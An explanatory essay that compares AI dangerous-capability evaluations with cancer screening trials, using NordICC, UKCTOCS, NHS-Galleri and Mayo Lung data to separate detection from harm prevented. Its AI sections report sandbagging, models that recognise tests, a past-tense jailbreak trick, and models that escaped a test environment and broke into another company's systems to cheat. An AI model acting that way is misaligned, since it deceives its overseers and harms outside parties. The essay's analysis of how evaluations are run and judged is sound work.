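# Judging AI dangerous-capability evaluations by the harm they prevent: what the comparison with medical screening trials shows

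## What a screening test and a dangerous-capability evaluation each measure

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm, such as producing a biological weapon or breaking into a hospital's computers. AI developers, government institutes and outside testers run these evaluations on new models, and the results influence whether and how a company releases a model. The testing is meant to prevent harm, but testers mostly report what they detected. Finding more dangerous capabilities this year than last year doesn't by itself show that anyone is safer.

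Medical researchers have worked on the same question in cancer screening for decades. Screening means testing people who have no symptoms, in the hope of finding a disease, or the growth that precedes it, early enough for treatment to help more than it would later. Most of the people tested do not have the disease, and the test or its follow-up will injure a few of them. So besides checking whether the test detects disease accurately, researchers randomly assign people to an offer of screening or to ordinary care, then count how many in each group fall ill and how many die.

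Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a test flags, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it clears. Suppose a clinic screens 10,000 people, of whom 100 have a cancer. A test with a sensitivity of 90% flags 90 of the 100 and misses 10. If its specificity is 95%, it clears 9,405 of the 9,900 people without cancer and wrongly flags the other 495. The detection rate, the share of all tested subjects that are correctly flagged, is 90 in 10,000, or 0.9%. These figures don't measure how many of the 90 lived longer because of the test. Some may have had tumours that would never have harmed them, and others may have had tumours that no treatment could stop.

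To find out whether screening prevents harm, researchers need to measure what happens to the whole population. Incidence is the number of new cases of a disease in a population over a given time. Disease-specific mortality is the number of deaths from that disease in the whole population, including people who never had the disease or never took the test. NordICC, a European trial that invited one group to have a colonoscopy and not the other, measured both. Incidence is harder to interpret. A test that only finds existing cancers raises it at first, while colonoscopy can lower it later because doctors remove growths before they turn malignant. Since deaths take years to accumulate, researchers often use a surrogate endpoint, an intermediate measure used in place of the outcome that matters, such as the number of precancerous growths a programme removes.

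### How testers look for dangerous capabilities

The cheapest evaluations to run are question sets, such as the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, which contains questions on biology, chemistry and computer security whose answers might be useful to an attacker. Agent tasks are closer to real work because the model gets tools such as a command line and has to complete a job, for example turning a known software flaw into a working attack. In expert red-teaming, specialists act as attackers and adapt their probes to the model they are testing. An uplift study measures how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with ordinary resources such as the internet.

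The faster of these methods give weaker evidence. Uplift studies come closest to addressing harm, but they are scarce. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) reviews the published uplift studies, including those by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, and criticises them for small samples, missing control conditions and methods too different to compare.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a technical report from an association of AI developers, describes how companies combine the methods. A developer may first compare a new model with an older one that it already considers safe enough. If the new model consistently scores lower, for example on biology questions, the developer can stop there. Otherwise it can look for bottlenecks, meaning skills that experts believe a would-be attacker lacks, such as handling cells in a laboratory, and test whether the model supplies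 them. If no bottleneck seems to remain, the developer can simulate a large part of the attack, with some novices using the model and others working without it. In practice, developers often mix these steps or run them in parallel. The report omits methods for checking whether safeguards work and for monitoring harm after release, so its account of good practice is almost entirely about detection.

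Even detection involves several quantities. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing language models, separates a model's knowledge, its resistance to harmful requests, and the harmfulness of its answers. Evaluators often use one of these as a stand-in for danger. A knowledge score overstates the risk if the model has hazardous knowledge but refuses to share it. If a model refuses nearly every request but gives usable instructions in the few remaining cases, its refusal rate makes it look safer than it is. A harm score covers only the answers the model gave.

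Sensitivity is harder to calculate for an AI evaluation than for a medical screening test. The calculation requires an independent way to learn who really had the disease, usually a biopsy or years of follow-up, and AI evaluators seldom have an equivalent. When a model fails a test, it may lack the capability, or the testers may not have drawn it out. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, point out that testers may give a model less computing time, fewer attempts or weaker tools than later users will have.

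### From a test result to a safeguard

Someone has to act on an evaluation's result, and many developers commit in advance to how they will respond in documents called frontier safety frameworks. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. These frameworks centre on if-then commitments, in which the developer promises to apply stated safeguards if a model reaches a stated capability threshold. The safeguards might be restricted access, filters on requests or tighter security against theft.

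OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines High capability as capability that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability as capability that could open new ones. OpenAI commits not to deploy a High model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risks. For a Critical model, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

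Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends to the whole industry. One of its thresholds is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons. For models with this ability, Anthropic promises filters, vetted exemptions for trusted users, payments to people who find ways round the filters, and security controls. For the industry, it recommends that a developer argue convincingly that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. That standard is closer to an outcome, but the developer meets it with an argument, without counting any outcomes. The tests behind the argument are also getting harder to interpret. In February 2026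 Anthropic (2026) wrote that confidently ruling out its threshold for automated AI research had become increasingly difficult and more subjective than the company would like. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* welcomed the risk reports that the policy now requires, but noted that they still rest largely on self-reporting.

OpenAI's handling of its model Astra in the summer of 2026 shows how a test can lead to a safeguard. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that, based on internal tests, it could not rule out that Astra had Critical capability in cyberattack. It said it was pausing work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. *Path to Astra* (2026), also from OpenAI, reports that in later testing the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of agent tasks built on known software flaws. Those flaws might have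 been in Astra's training data, so OpenAI assembled a test of 20 more recent ones. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led trials, it also took over a computer through a hardened browser.

OpenAI concluded that Astra met the threshold, delayed parts of its development and release, and limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers. It also trained the model to refuse more. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into helping with attacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor. OpenAI released Astra generally on 3 September, alongside its *Safety overview* (2026). The refusal rate is a surrogate endpoint, a second test result, this one for the safeguard. OpenAI gave no estimate in either announcement of how many attacks the safeguards would prevent. The framework is due to change. In *Pacing model development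 in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it needed an approach extending beyond the current version.

### The two chains side by side

| Link | Cancer screening | Dangerous-capability evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | A person without symptoms | An AI model, usually before release |
| Test | Colonoscopy, mammogram | Question set, agent task, red-teaming, uplift study |
| Positive result | A tumour or suspicious growth | A capability at or near a threshold |
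| Decision | Doctor and patient decide whether to treat | Developer decides whether to release, restrict or hold back |
| Treatment or safeguard | Surgery, drugs | Filters, restricted access, tighter security |
| Outcome | Illness and death from the disease | Outbreaks, successful attacks, deaths, losses |

A detection rate covers two rows of this table, the test and the positive result. Getting from there to the outcome takes three more quantities. Let *D* be the number of models in which testers correctly find a dangerous capability, *c* the share of those findings that change what the developer does, *e* the share of the expected harm that the changed safeguards remove, and *h* the average harm that such a model would lead to without them. Then, roughly,

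harm averted = *D* × *c* × *e* × *h*

and any harm that the testing itself causes comes off the total.

Evaluators report something like *D*. If the developer would have installed the same filters without the testing, *c* is zero and the testing prevented no harm, however accurate it was. If attackers get round the filters or switch to another company's model, *e* is small. Anthropic gave a version of this reasoning when it rewrote its policy, saying that what matters to society is the risk from all developers together, which one company's restraint may not lower.

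The detection rate alone cannot show whether anyone is safer. In an invented example, evaluations produce ten correct findings, half of which change a decision, and the resulting safeguards remove 40% of the harm. The harm averted equals what two unguarded models would cause. If the number of findings doubles to 20 but only a quarter of them change a decision, the harm averted is the same. *D* can also rise because models have become more capable, in which case danger rises along with detection, or because testers have become better at drawing capabilities out.

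### The evaluation gap

Bengio and colleagues question the assumption made so far that a positive result describes the model correctly. They use the term "evaluation gap" for the finding that performance in pre-release tests does not reliably predict a model's usefulness or risk in the real world, and they attribute it to three weaknesses. Many tests do not measure the capability they are meant to, for example because a model can reach the right multiple-choice answer by a shortcut. Models can also underperform on purpose, and it has become more common for them to distinguish tests from real use.

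Benchmark scores can also miss unsafe behaviour. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers tuned language models to sound warm. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. Finally, testers cannot foresee every way a system will fail. For example, putting a harmful request into the past tense has been enough to get past some models' safety training.

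These examples mostly concern differences between a model's test results and its behaviour once people use it. Harm also depends on what the developer does with the results, whether the safeguards hold and what attackers do instead. Even an evaluation that predicted the model's behaviour perfectly would not predict these. Bengio and colleagues found little evidence on how well current practices reduce risk, because incident reporting and monitoring are patchy.

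Ziosi and colleagues list linking evaluation results to real-world harm as an open problem on which researchers have no consensus. They argue that capability assessments show what a model can do but not, by themselves, how much risk it poses. Real tasks have vague goals and outcomes that are hard to measure, most tests cover one model in isolation, and realistic studies with enough qualified people are slow, expensive and sometimes a security risk themselves.

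They also ask how developers and others could collect data after release on where a model is used, what people do with it and what harm follows, and how to connect that data to the earlier risk analysis. An established standard for risk assessment already recommends comparing predicted with actual outcomes. This would be the closest equivalent in AI testing to the follow-up in a screening trial, but without a control group it could not separate the effect of the testing from other changes over the same period. The available data is also limited, and public registers such as the AI Incident Database depend on voluntary reports.

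### What would count as an outcome

In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, published by the Washington research institute CSIS, Carter Musheno proposes that evaluators name a harmful outcome and an actor, then measure how much closer the model brings the actor to that outcome. This is better than testing whether the model can complete an impressive task. But closeness to harm is still an intermediate measure. The downstream outcome is the harm that the testing is meant to prevent, and it differs from field to field.

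In biology, the harm to measure would be illness and death from the deliberate release of a pathogen or toxin. Investigators could also count earlier events, such as attempted attacks or cases in which someone had obtained a usable agent. A well-written laboratory protocol is even further removed from the harm, and better protocols have not so far translated reliably into better laboratory work. The worst events are also very rare. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons concerns attacks with consequences comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse, and the yearly count of those would almost certainly be zero with or without evaluations.

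Cyberattacks are common enough to count their outcomes: successful intrusions, hours a hospital or utility is out of action, money lost and people hurt. Ziosi and colleagues describe a scenario in which criminals use AI to collect email addresses, write malware and compose convincing messages, and small businesses lose more to ransomware as a result. A fair count would have to include every intrusion, whether or not the attacker used AI, because defenders use the same models to find and repair flaws. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to hinder some legitimate defensive work, at least at first. A safeguard that stopped a few attackers but slowed many defenders could increase total losses.

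Loss of control over AI agents is the hardest of the three to measure. Bengio and colleagues define it as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. By that definition there may be no cases for years, so a study would need to count smaller, related events, such as unauthorised actions by agents that damage someone outside the company. One happened in July 2026, when OpenAI models undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, for information that would help them cheat on the test. Because the evaluation itself led to this harm, a trial of evaluation regimes would have to count it against evaluation, as screening trials count bowel perforations from colonoscopies against screening.

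Anthropic's threshold for misaligned systems poses a different problem because the harm it describes is sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe substantially more likely. That outcome is a change in probability, which no register of incidents could record. The closest countable events would be acts such as tampering with the training of a successor model or with the evidence people use to judge its safety.

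## Randomised screening trials: cancers found and deaths prevented

### NordICC: fewer cancers, an uncertain effect on deaths

NordICC, the Nordic-European Initiative on Colorectal Cancer, tests whether offering people a single colonoscopy, an examination of the large bowel with a camera, protects them from bowel cancer. Between 2009 and 2014, researchers drew apparently healthy people aged 55 to 64 from population registers in Poland, Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands and invited a random third of them to have a colonoscopy. The others got no invitation and no screening. The researchers took the outcomes for both groups from cancer and death registers.

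*Long-term effects of colonoscopy screening on colorectal cancer incidence and mortality* (Kaminski, Kalager and Loberg, 2026) reports 13-year results for 84,583 people in Norway, Poland and Sweden. Bowel cancer developed in 375 of the 28,217 people invited to screening and 912 of the 56,366 who were not invited. The 13-year risk was 1.46% with an invitation and 1.80% without one. (Both risks are a little higher than the raw proportions because the researchers had not yet followed everyone for 13 years.) The ratio of the two risks is 0.81, so an invitation cut the risk by 19%. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of ratios compatible with the data, is 0.71 to 0.90, which is entirely below 1, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

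The absolute difference is 0.34 percentage points, or 34 fewer cancers for every 10,000 people invited. A health service would therefore have to invite about 294 people (1 ÷ 0.0034) to prevent one cancer. Three years earlier the number was 455, according to *Effect of Colonoscopy Screening on Risks of Colorectal Cancer and Related Death* (2022). The relative reduction barely changed over those years, but more cancers appeared in both groups and the absolute difference between them widened.

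The effect on deaths is much less clear. Bowel cancer killed 106 people in the invited group (0.41%) and 236 in the other group (0.47%). The risk ratio is 0.88, with an interval from 0.68 to 1.08, so the data are compatible with anything from 32% fewer deaths to 8% more. Deaths from all causes were almost identical, at 16.30% and 16.34%. Bowel cancer accounted for only about 3% of all deaths, so even a large reduction in bowel cancer deaths would barely change the total. The colonoscopies did little harm. Fifteen people had major bleeding after a doctor removed a growth, and nobody had a perforated bowel or died from the procedure within 30 days.

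### Counting everyone who was offered the test

Only 11,841 of the 28,217 people invited, or 42%, had the colonoscopy. Uptake ranged from 33% in Poland to 61% in Norway, according to the American Gastroenterological Association's report *Colonoscopy screening lowered colorectal cancer incidence 19% over 13 years*. The results above count everyone invited because they come from an intention-to-screen analysis, which compares everyone offered the test, whether or not they took it, with everyone not offered it.

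The analysis keeps everyone in the group that chance assigned them to, including invited people who never had a colonoscopy. People who accept an invitation may smoke less, eat better or see a doctor sooner than people who ignore it, so they might have had fewer cancers even without screening. Comparing only them with the uninvited group would mix those differences with the effect of the test. Keeping everyone in their assigned group also measures the effect of inviting people, which is what a health ministry needs to know because it can send invitations but can't make people turn up.

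A person deciding whether to have a colonoscopy wants to know what it does for those who have it. The researchers therefore made a per-protocol estimate of the effect the trial would have found if everyone invited had attended. Their method, instrumental variable analysis, uses the random invitation to avoid bias from self-selection. If an invitation does nothing for people who ignore it, the whole reduction of 0.34 percentage points must have come from the 42% who attended, and 0.34 divided by 0.42 is about 0.8. The published estimate is a fall in risk from 1.80% to 1.00%, a 45% reduction, or one cancer prevented for every 125 colonoscopies. Applying that figure to everyone assumes that the people who stayed away would have benefited as much as those who attended.

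The per-protocol estimate is that deaths fell from 0.47% to 0.33%. This is a risk ratio of 0.70, with a wide interval from 0.26 to 1.25. Adjusting for low uptake increases both the estimated effect and its uncertainty.

### Too few deaths to settle the question

A trial's statistical power is its chance of detecting a real effect of a given size. When the outcome is death, power depends more on how many people die than on how many take part. The designers of NordICC expected 0.82% of the unscreened group to die of bowel cancer, but only 0.47% did. New cancers appeared about as often as predicted, so a smaller share of patients than expected must have died of the disease. The investigators suggest that better treatment was the reason.

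The low death rate weakened the trial, but the result was also unclear because the measured effect was small. By a rough calculation, if people had died at the expected rate and the invited group had still had 12% fewer deaths, the confidence interval would have run from about 0.74 to 1.05, which is narrower than the real one but still includes 1. If the invited group had instead had 20% fewer deaths, the result would have been statistically significant with the expected number of deaths, but just short of significance with the actual number.

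Better treatment may also have reduced the true effect. If doctors can cure more of the people who come in with symptoms, early detection can prevent fewer deaths.

### Objections to NordICC

The most obvious criticism of the trial is its low uptake. The investigators expected this when they planned the trial, and their best answer to it is the per-protocol estimate. A second criticism is that the doctors may have missed too many growths. The investigators reply that only 65 of the 11,841 people examined (0.55%) were diagnosed with bowel cancer later in the 13 years. The figure in Poland's national screening programme was 0.38% over ten years, so both rates are about 0.04% a year. This suggests that the colonoscopies were of ordinary quality or better, though more thorough examinations might still have prevented more cancers.

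The contrast with sigmoidoscopy is harder to explain. A sigmoidoscope reaches only the lower part of the bowel, so one would expect colonoscopy to do at least as well. Meester and Ladabaum compared NordICC's ten-year results with those of four sigmoidoscopy trials in *Contrasts in colorectal cancer incidence and mortality in screening trials of sigmoidoscopy*. All five trials found significantly fewer cancers with screening, with similar incidence ratios of 0.77 to 0.82. Like NordICC, two of the sigmoidoscopy trials found no significant fall in bowel cancer deaths at ten years. On this evidence, NordICC is less of an outlier than it first appears.

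For the first seven years of NordICC, more people died of bowel cancer in the screening group than in the comparison group, which happened in none of the other trials. In PLCO, an American sigmoidoscopy trial, deaths were already lower in the screening group by the second year. The cancers that screening found in PLCO were also much less likely to be advanced, whereas the NordICC investigators saw no clinically relevant shift towards earlier stages. Meester and Ladabaum do not settle on a cause, and call for a case-by-case analysis of NordICC's cancers and deaths. Part of the explanation may be that colonoscopy worked better in the lower bowel, which a sigmoidoscope can also reach. Cancers there fell by 21%, while the estimated fall in the upper bowel was 9%, with an interval that included no effect.

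Follow-up may also have been too short. A growth removed at 60 might not have killed the patient until 75 or later, and the trial is still running. Aasma Shaukat, a gastroenterologist at New York University, told the AGA that the trial was underpowered for deaths and needed longer follow-up. In a commentary for *The Lancet*, Shaukat also asked how many procedures it takes to avert one death, and how much they take away from other care. If the uncertain estimates are right, averting one death takes roughly 700 colonoscopies, or 1,700 invitations.

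The investigators argue that screening might be justified because it prevents cancer, even if it doesn't reduce the risk of dying. That is reasonable for colonoscopy, because bowel cancer can mean major surgery and months of chemotherapy, and a person who avoids it benefits even if treatment would have succeeded. But the argument doesn't apply to a test that only finds the same cancers sooner, since such a test doesn't reduce the number of people who get the disease.

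### UKCTOCS: earlier detection without fewer deaths

Ovarian cancer looked like a good candidate for screening. More than 90% of women survive when doctors find it at stage I, when it is confined to the ovaries, but most women learn of it after it has spread. The UK Collaborative Trial of Ovarian Cancer Screening (UKCTOCS) tested whether finding it earlier would save lives.

The UKCTOCS researchers invited 1.24 million women aged 50 to 74 and, between 2001 and 2005, randomised the 202,638 who joined, whereas NordICC randomised people before inviting them. Because the women in UKCTOCS had already volunteered, about 80% kept up with their screening, which gave the trial more power. But volunteers may differ from other women, so the results are a weaker guide to what would happen if a health service invited everybody.

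Half of the women had no screening, a quarter had a yearly ultrasound scan, and a quarter had multimodal screening, which began with a yearly blood test for a protein called CA125. A computer program checked whether each woman's level was rising above her own baseline, and women at raised risk then had a scan. Screening stopped at the end of 2011, and follow-up continued to June 2020, a median of 16.3 years after the women joined.

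Menon, Gentry-Maharaj and colleagues (2021), in *Ovarian cancer population screening and mortality after long-term follow-up*, found that multimodal screening had clearly changed the stage at which women learned of their cancer. Stage I cancers were 47.2% more common than in the unscreened group, and stage IV cancers, which have spread to distant organs, were 24.5% less common. Here are their counts converted to rates per 10,000 women:

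| | Multimodal screening | No screening |
|---|---|---|
| Stage I | 30.6 | 20.9 |
| Stage II | 8.3 | 7.2 |
| Stage III | 47.8 | 50.3 |
| Stage IV | 15.4 | 20.5 |
| Deaths from the disease | 58.5 | 61.1 |

In all three groups, including the ultrasound group, 0.6% of the women died of the disease. The small difference in the last row could easily be due to chance.

An earlier analysis, after about 11 years, had suggested 15% fewer deaths with multimodal screening, and the gap between the groups seemed to be widening. The researchers extended the follow-up to see whether the gap would keep growing, but it closed. From 2015 onwards, the death rate was slightly higher in the multimodal group (ratio 1.05, interval 0.86 to 1.30).

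### Why earlier detection did not save lives

In *Tumour stage, treatment, and survival of women with high-grade serous tubo-ovarian cancer*, Menon, Gentry-Maharaj and colleagues (2023) re-examined the trial to find out what had gone wrong. They focused on high-grade serous cancer, the aggressive form that causes most ovarian cancer deaths. In each group, 0.5% of women were diagnosed with it, so overdiagnosis (finding cancers that would never have caused harm) does not explain the result.

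Screening had somewhat helped the women with this cancer. In the multimodal group, 75% had advanced disease at diagnosis, compared with 86% in the unscreened group. More of them had surgery as their first treatment (61% against 42%), and surgeons more often removed all visible tumour (46% against 30%). About the same share of each group received combination chemotherapy (55% and 56%).

These women also lived longer. Eighteen years after joining the trial, 21% of those in the multimodal group had survived the disease, against 14% in the unscreened group. But the difference disappeared when the researchers compared all randomised women, including healthy ones. High-grade serous cancer had killed about 40 in every 10,000 women in the multimodal group and 44 in the unscreened group. The comparison among patients relies on the two groups having had similar cancers, and the researchers could not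 rule out some lead-time bias, the false appearance of benefit that comes from counting survival from an earlier diagnosis.

The researchers give several reasons for the small effect. The gain in early detection was modest, and three-quarters of these cancers were still advanced when doctors found them. Treatment was also not always adequate. Guidelines did not recommend chemotherapy for all women with early high-grade serous cancer until 2013, after the screening had ended. The biggest obstacle may be the disease itself. Cells from precancerous patches in the fallopian tube can break off and become malignant elsewhere in the abdomen, so a cancer may have begun to spread before any test for invasive disease could find it. About half of the women with a stage I cancer of this type died of it, and the proportion was nearly the same with and without screening.

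The test found real cancers, and the findings changed what doctors did, so the first two quantities in the earlier formula for harm averted were adequate. The third, the share of harm that the response removes, was too small. A more sensitive test might have found more cancers at stage I, but half of those women would still have died unless treatment improved as well.

### NHS-Galleri: four times as many cancers found by screening

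The newest of the large trials, NHS-Galleri, evaluated a blood test that aims to find many cancers at once. The test, Galleri, is made by the American company GRAIL. It detects chemical patterns on loose fragments of DNA, some of which come from tumours, and predicts which organ those fragments came from. In the trial, 142,250 people in England aged 50 to 77 gave blood at up to three annual visits. The laboratory tested samples from a randomly chosen half of the participants and stored the rest. Since everyone gave blood, neither the participants nor the staff knew at first who was in which group. GRAIL funded the trial and ran it with an academic trials unit.

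The test detected cancer fairly well. *Performance of a multi-cancer early detection test* (Neal, Dolly and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,801 positive results over the three rounds, of which 937 led to a cancer diagnosis. The test's positive predictive value, the share of people with a positive result who had cancer, was therefore 52%. Specificity was 99.55%. Sensitivity was 31% for all cancers but higher for a chosen set of 12 types that cause most cancer deaths.

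Sasieni, Johnson and colleagues (2026) published the main results in the *New England Journal of Medicine* on 22 September 2026, in *Impact of Multi-Cancer Early Detection Test on Late-Stage Cancer Diagnosis*. Screening of any kind found 1,173 cancers in the tested group and 290 in the control group, which had only the usual NHS programmes, a difference of 883. But in total, 3,637 people in the tested group and 3,400 in the control group were diagnosed with cancer, a difference of only 237. The other 646 were offset by a fall in cancers found in the ordinary way, mostly after symptoms. So nearly three-quarters of the extra cancers credited to screening would probably have been found during the trial anyway. The remaining 237 may be cancers that have yet to be found in the control group, or they may be overdiagnosed, but it is too early to tell.

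The trial's main outcome was a surrogate endpoint, the number of stage III and IV cancers of the 12 chosen types. *Clinical Significance of a Multicancer Screening Trial With Stage-Based End Points*, a modelling study that predates the results, calls this choice unprecedented and notes that it raises questions about how to interpret the results. The designers had projected a fall of about 20%, but 706 people in the tested group had a late-stage cancer, compared with 688 in the control group. The rate ratio was 1.03 (interval 0.92 to 1.14), so even a 10% reduction over this period is unlikely.

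### The fall in stage IV cancers

The test's best result was a 14% fall in stage IV cancers of the 12 types. The fall was 9% in the first round, 22% in the second and 26% in the third. Emergency diagnoses, which tend to go with poorer survival, fell by 21%. In the NHS-Galleri trial's announcement, Charles Swanton, one of its two chief investigators, calls the stage IV reduction clinically meaningful because, for many cancers, patients do far better if doctors find the disease before that stage.

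The tested group had 53 fewer stage IV cancers than the control group but 73 more stage III cancers. Harpal Kumar of GRAIL offers two explanations in LabMedica International's *GRAIL Presents Full Results from NHS-Galleri Trial at ASCO 2026* (2026). Some cancers that would have reached stage IV were found at stage III instead, and other stage III cancers have counterparts in the control group that nobody has diagnosed yet. The timing is consistent with his account. Late-stage cancers were 19% more common in the tested group in the first round, when the test was picking up cancers that had built up over years, and 12% less common in the third. If Kumar is right, the missing cancers in the control group should be diagnosed over the next few years.

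There are still good reasons for caution about the stage IV figures. Under the trial's rules, formal testing stopped once the main outcome had failed, so these figures are descriptive. The interval for the overall 14% reduction only just reaches 1, which would mean no reduction, and the reductions of more than 20% that Swanton stresses leave out the first round. In UKCTOCS, stage IV ovarian cancer fell by 24.5%, more than the overall fall here, but screening did not measurably reduce deaths. Galleri covers many cancers, some of which respond better to early treatment than ovarian cancer does, so it could still reduce deaths, but the stage figures cannot show whether it will.

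The investigators plan to repeat the main analysis with another 12 months of data, and to compare cancer deaths three and six years after the final visits. Even those comparisons may not show whether screening reduces deaths, because the trial, as Sasieni and colleagues acknowledge, was not large enough to detect a difference in mortality. GRAIL (2026) announced in October that it would present further data from the trial at two cancer conferences.

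Regulators and doctors have had to take a position in the meantime. The journal's accompanying editorial, quoted in *Grail multicancer early detection test* (Levin-Scherz, 2026), gave "an unambiguous 'no'" on whether the test was ready for population-wide screening. McGill University's *This Blood Test Screens for Cancer. Should You Vote for It?* reports that a US Food and Drug Administration advisory committee was split and that one member changed his vote twice. In October, The Cancer Letter's *Letai* (2026) reported that the test was heading for approval even though Anthony Letai, the director of the US National Cancer Institute, thought the data did not support widespread use.

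### What the unscreened group adds

In the NordICC trial, about 0.41% of people invited for a colonoscopy died of bowel cancer, compared with 0.47% of those not invited. The researchers had forecast 0.82%. If they had invited everybody and compared the result with their forecast, they would have concluded that invitations halve the death rate. About 85% of that apparent improvement also occurred in the uninvited group, so the invitations did not cause that part.

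Comparison groups chosen without randomising, such as people in a neighbouring region or people who declined the test, usually differ from the screened group in age, income or habits. Statisticians can adjust only for the differences they have measured. When chance alone decides who gets the test, large groups come out similar in both measured and unmeasured characteristics. In NHS-Galleri, the median age was 66 in both groups, and 54.8% of one and 55.1% of the other had never smoked.

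An unscreened group is also the only way to measure how many cancers screening prevents, because cancers that never occur can't be counted among its findings. In NordICC, screening detected about 60 cancers in the invited group. Over the same 13 years, that group had almost 100 fewer cancers than it would have had at the uninvited group's rate.

AI developers have no comparison group like the people in a screening trial who are not invited for screening. If attacks increase after a company restricts a model, the restrictions may still have prevented some. Similarly, bowel cancer cases kept accumulating among people invited for a colonoscopy, even though the invitations prevented other cases.

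## Lead-time and length bias: why earlier detection can look like benefit

Screening can raise five-year survival, the share of patients still alive five years after diagnosis, without postponing any deaths. Doctors usually report survival this way, and it is the easiest way to judge a screening programme when there is no unscreened group for comparison. Lead-time bias and length bias can both raise the figure, and both can also make early warnings about AI models look more useful than they are.

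### Lead-time bias

Suppose a man has a cancer that will kill him at 70 whatever his doctors do. Without screening, symptoms lead to a diagnosis at 67, and he dies three years later. With screening, a test finds the cancer at 60, and he dies ten years later. If every patient were like him, five-year survival would be 0% without screening and 100% with it, although everyone would die at 70 either way.

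The lead time is the seven years by which the test brought the diagnosis forward. Survival is measured from diagnosis, so the man's survival time includes all seven years. This false gain is called lead-time bias.

The bias also appears when patients differ in how long they survive. Let *S*(*t*) be the share of patients alive *t* years after symptoms would have led to a diagnosis. If screening moves every diagnosis forward by *L* years and changes nothing else, the share alive *t* years after diagnosis becomes *S*(*t* − *L*), as long as *t* is greater than *L*. Suppose half of the remaining patients die every two years, so five-year survival is 18%. With a lead time of three years, five-year survival rises to the old two-year figure of 50%.

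Politicians have set targets that are open to this bias. Prospect's *The dark side of early diagnosis* (2018) quotes a promise by Theresa May, then the British prime minister, that each year "22,000 fewer people will die within five years of their diagnosis". The health service could keep that promise by diagnosing people sooner, even if none of them lived any longer.

Doctors' own experience can also mislead them. The US National Cancer Institute recounts a conversation between the biostatistician Donald Berry and an oncologist. The oncologist said that before mammography, a patient with breast cancer was dead five years later, whereas now patients were still coming back healthy after 15 years. Berry replied that lead-time bias could explain the whole difference.

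Randomised trials avoid the problem by counting deaths in everyone who took part. Newman and Kohn (2019) explain in their textbook chapter *Screening tests* that survival and mortality have different denominators. Survival is calculated only among people with a diagnosis, whereas mortality is calculated among everyone at risk. Screening changes both who is in the diagnosed group and when their survival time starts. A trial measures time from randomisation, before anyone has a test result. If the man in the example joined a trial at 58, he would die 12 years into it whichever group he was in. Newman and Kohn advise being immediately suspicious of any screening study that reports its benefit as longer survival.

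Counting deaths from a disease can also mislead, because someone has to decide what each person died of. Doctors may blame an unclear death on a cancer they already know about, which makes screening look worse. They may also fail to connect a death to complications of the screening or treatment, which makes screening look better. Counting deaths from all causes avoids both errors, but, as in NordICC, the disease usually causes too small a share of those deaths for an effect to show.

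### Length bias

Length bias is the tendency of periodic tests to catch slow-growing problems more often than fast ones. Suppose doctors test people every January, the test finds every tumour that is detectable that day, and treatment does nothing. Slow tumours are detectable for four years before they cause symptoms, and fast ones for three months.

| Tumour | Detectable from | Symptoms from | How doctors find it |
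|---|---|---|---|
| Slow A | March, year 1 | March, year 5 | Test in January, year 2 |
| Slow B | September, year 1 | September, year 5 | Test in January, year 2 |
| Fast C | February, year 2 | May, year 2 | Symptoms |
| Fast D | May, year 2 | August, year 2 | Symptoms |
| Fast E | August, year 2 | November, year 2 | Symptoms |
| Fast F | November, year 2 | February, year 3 | Test in January, year 3 |

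The tests catch both slow tumours but only one of the four fast ones. If a tumour is detectable for *d* months and the tests are *I* months apart, the chance of catching it before symptoms is *d*/*I*, up to a maximum of 1. For the fast tumours, the chance is 3/12, or 25%.

Suppose slow tumours kill people six years after symptoms begin, and fast ones after one year. Two of the three patients diagnosed by screening live at least five years, compared with none of the three diagnosed from symptoms. Correcting for lead time by counting from the first symptoms doesn't remove the difference, because screening has picked out the patients who were going to live longer anyway.

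### Longer survival, but no fewer deaths

The Mayo Lung Project shows how far survival and mortality can diverge. According to *Exploring the uncertainties of early detection results*, researchers randomised 9,211 male smokers to two groups between 1971 and 1983. One group had a chest X-ray and a laboratory test of their sputum every four months for six years. The other received the Mayo Clinic's usual advice to have these tests once a year.

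The frequent tests found more cancers and found them earlier. *Lung cancer screening*, a review of imaging and biomarkers, reports 206 cases in the frequently tested group, 29% more than the 160 in the usual-care group. According to another review, also titled *Lung cancer screening*, 69% of patients with early-stage disease in the frequently tested group survived five years, compared with 54% in the usual-care group. Median survival for these early-stage patients was 16 years with frequent testing and five years with usual care.

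Yet lung cancer killed 122 men in the frequently tested group and 115 in the other. A third review, *Lung Cancer Screening*, on practice in the United States, gives these as rates of 3.2 and 3.0 deaths per 1,000 person-years (a person-year is one person followed for one year). Death rates from all causes were also nearly identical, at 24.9 and 24.8.

The trial could have missed a benefit. By a rough calculation, these death counts are compatible with a true reduction of about 15%, and any yearly tests in the usual-care group would have narrowed the difference between the groups. But longer follow-up did not reveal a benefit. After a median of 20.5 years, Newman and Kohn report, the frequently tested group had somewhat more lung cancer deaths, a difference that could have been due to chance (P = 0.09). The extra cancers found in that group were early ones that surgeons could remove, and there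 was no matching fall in late-stage cancers. This suggests overdiagnosis raised the survival figures, as did lead time and length bias.

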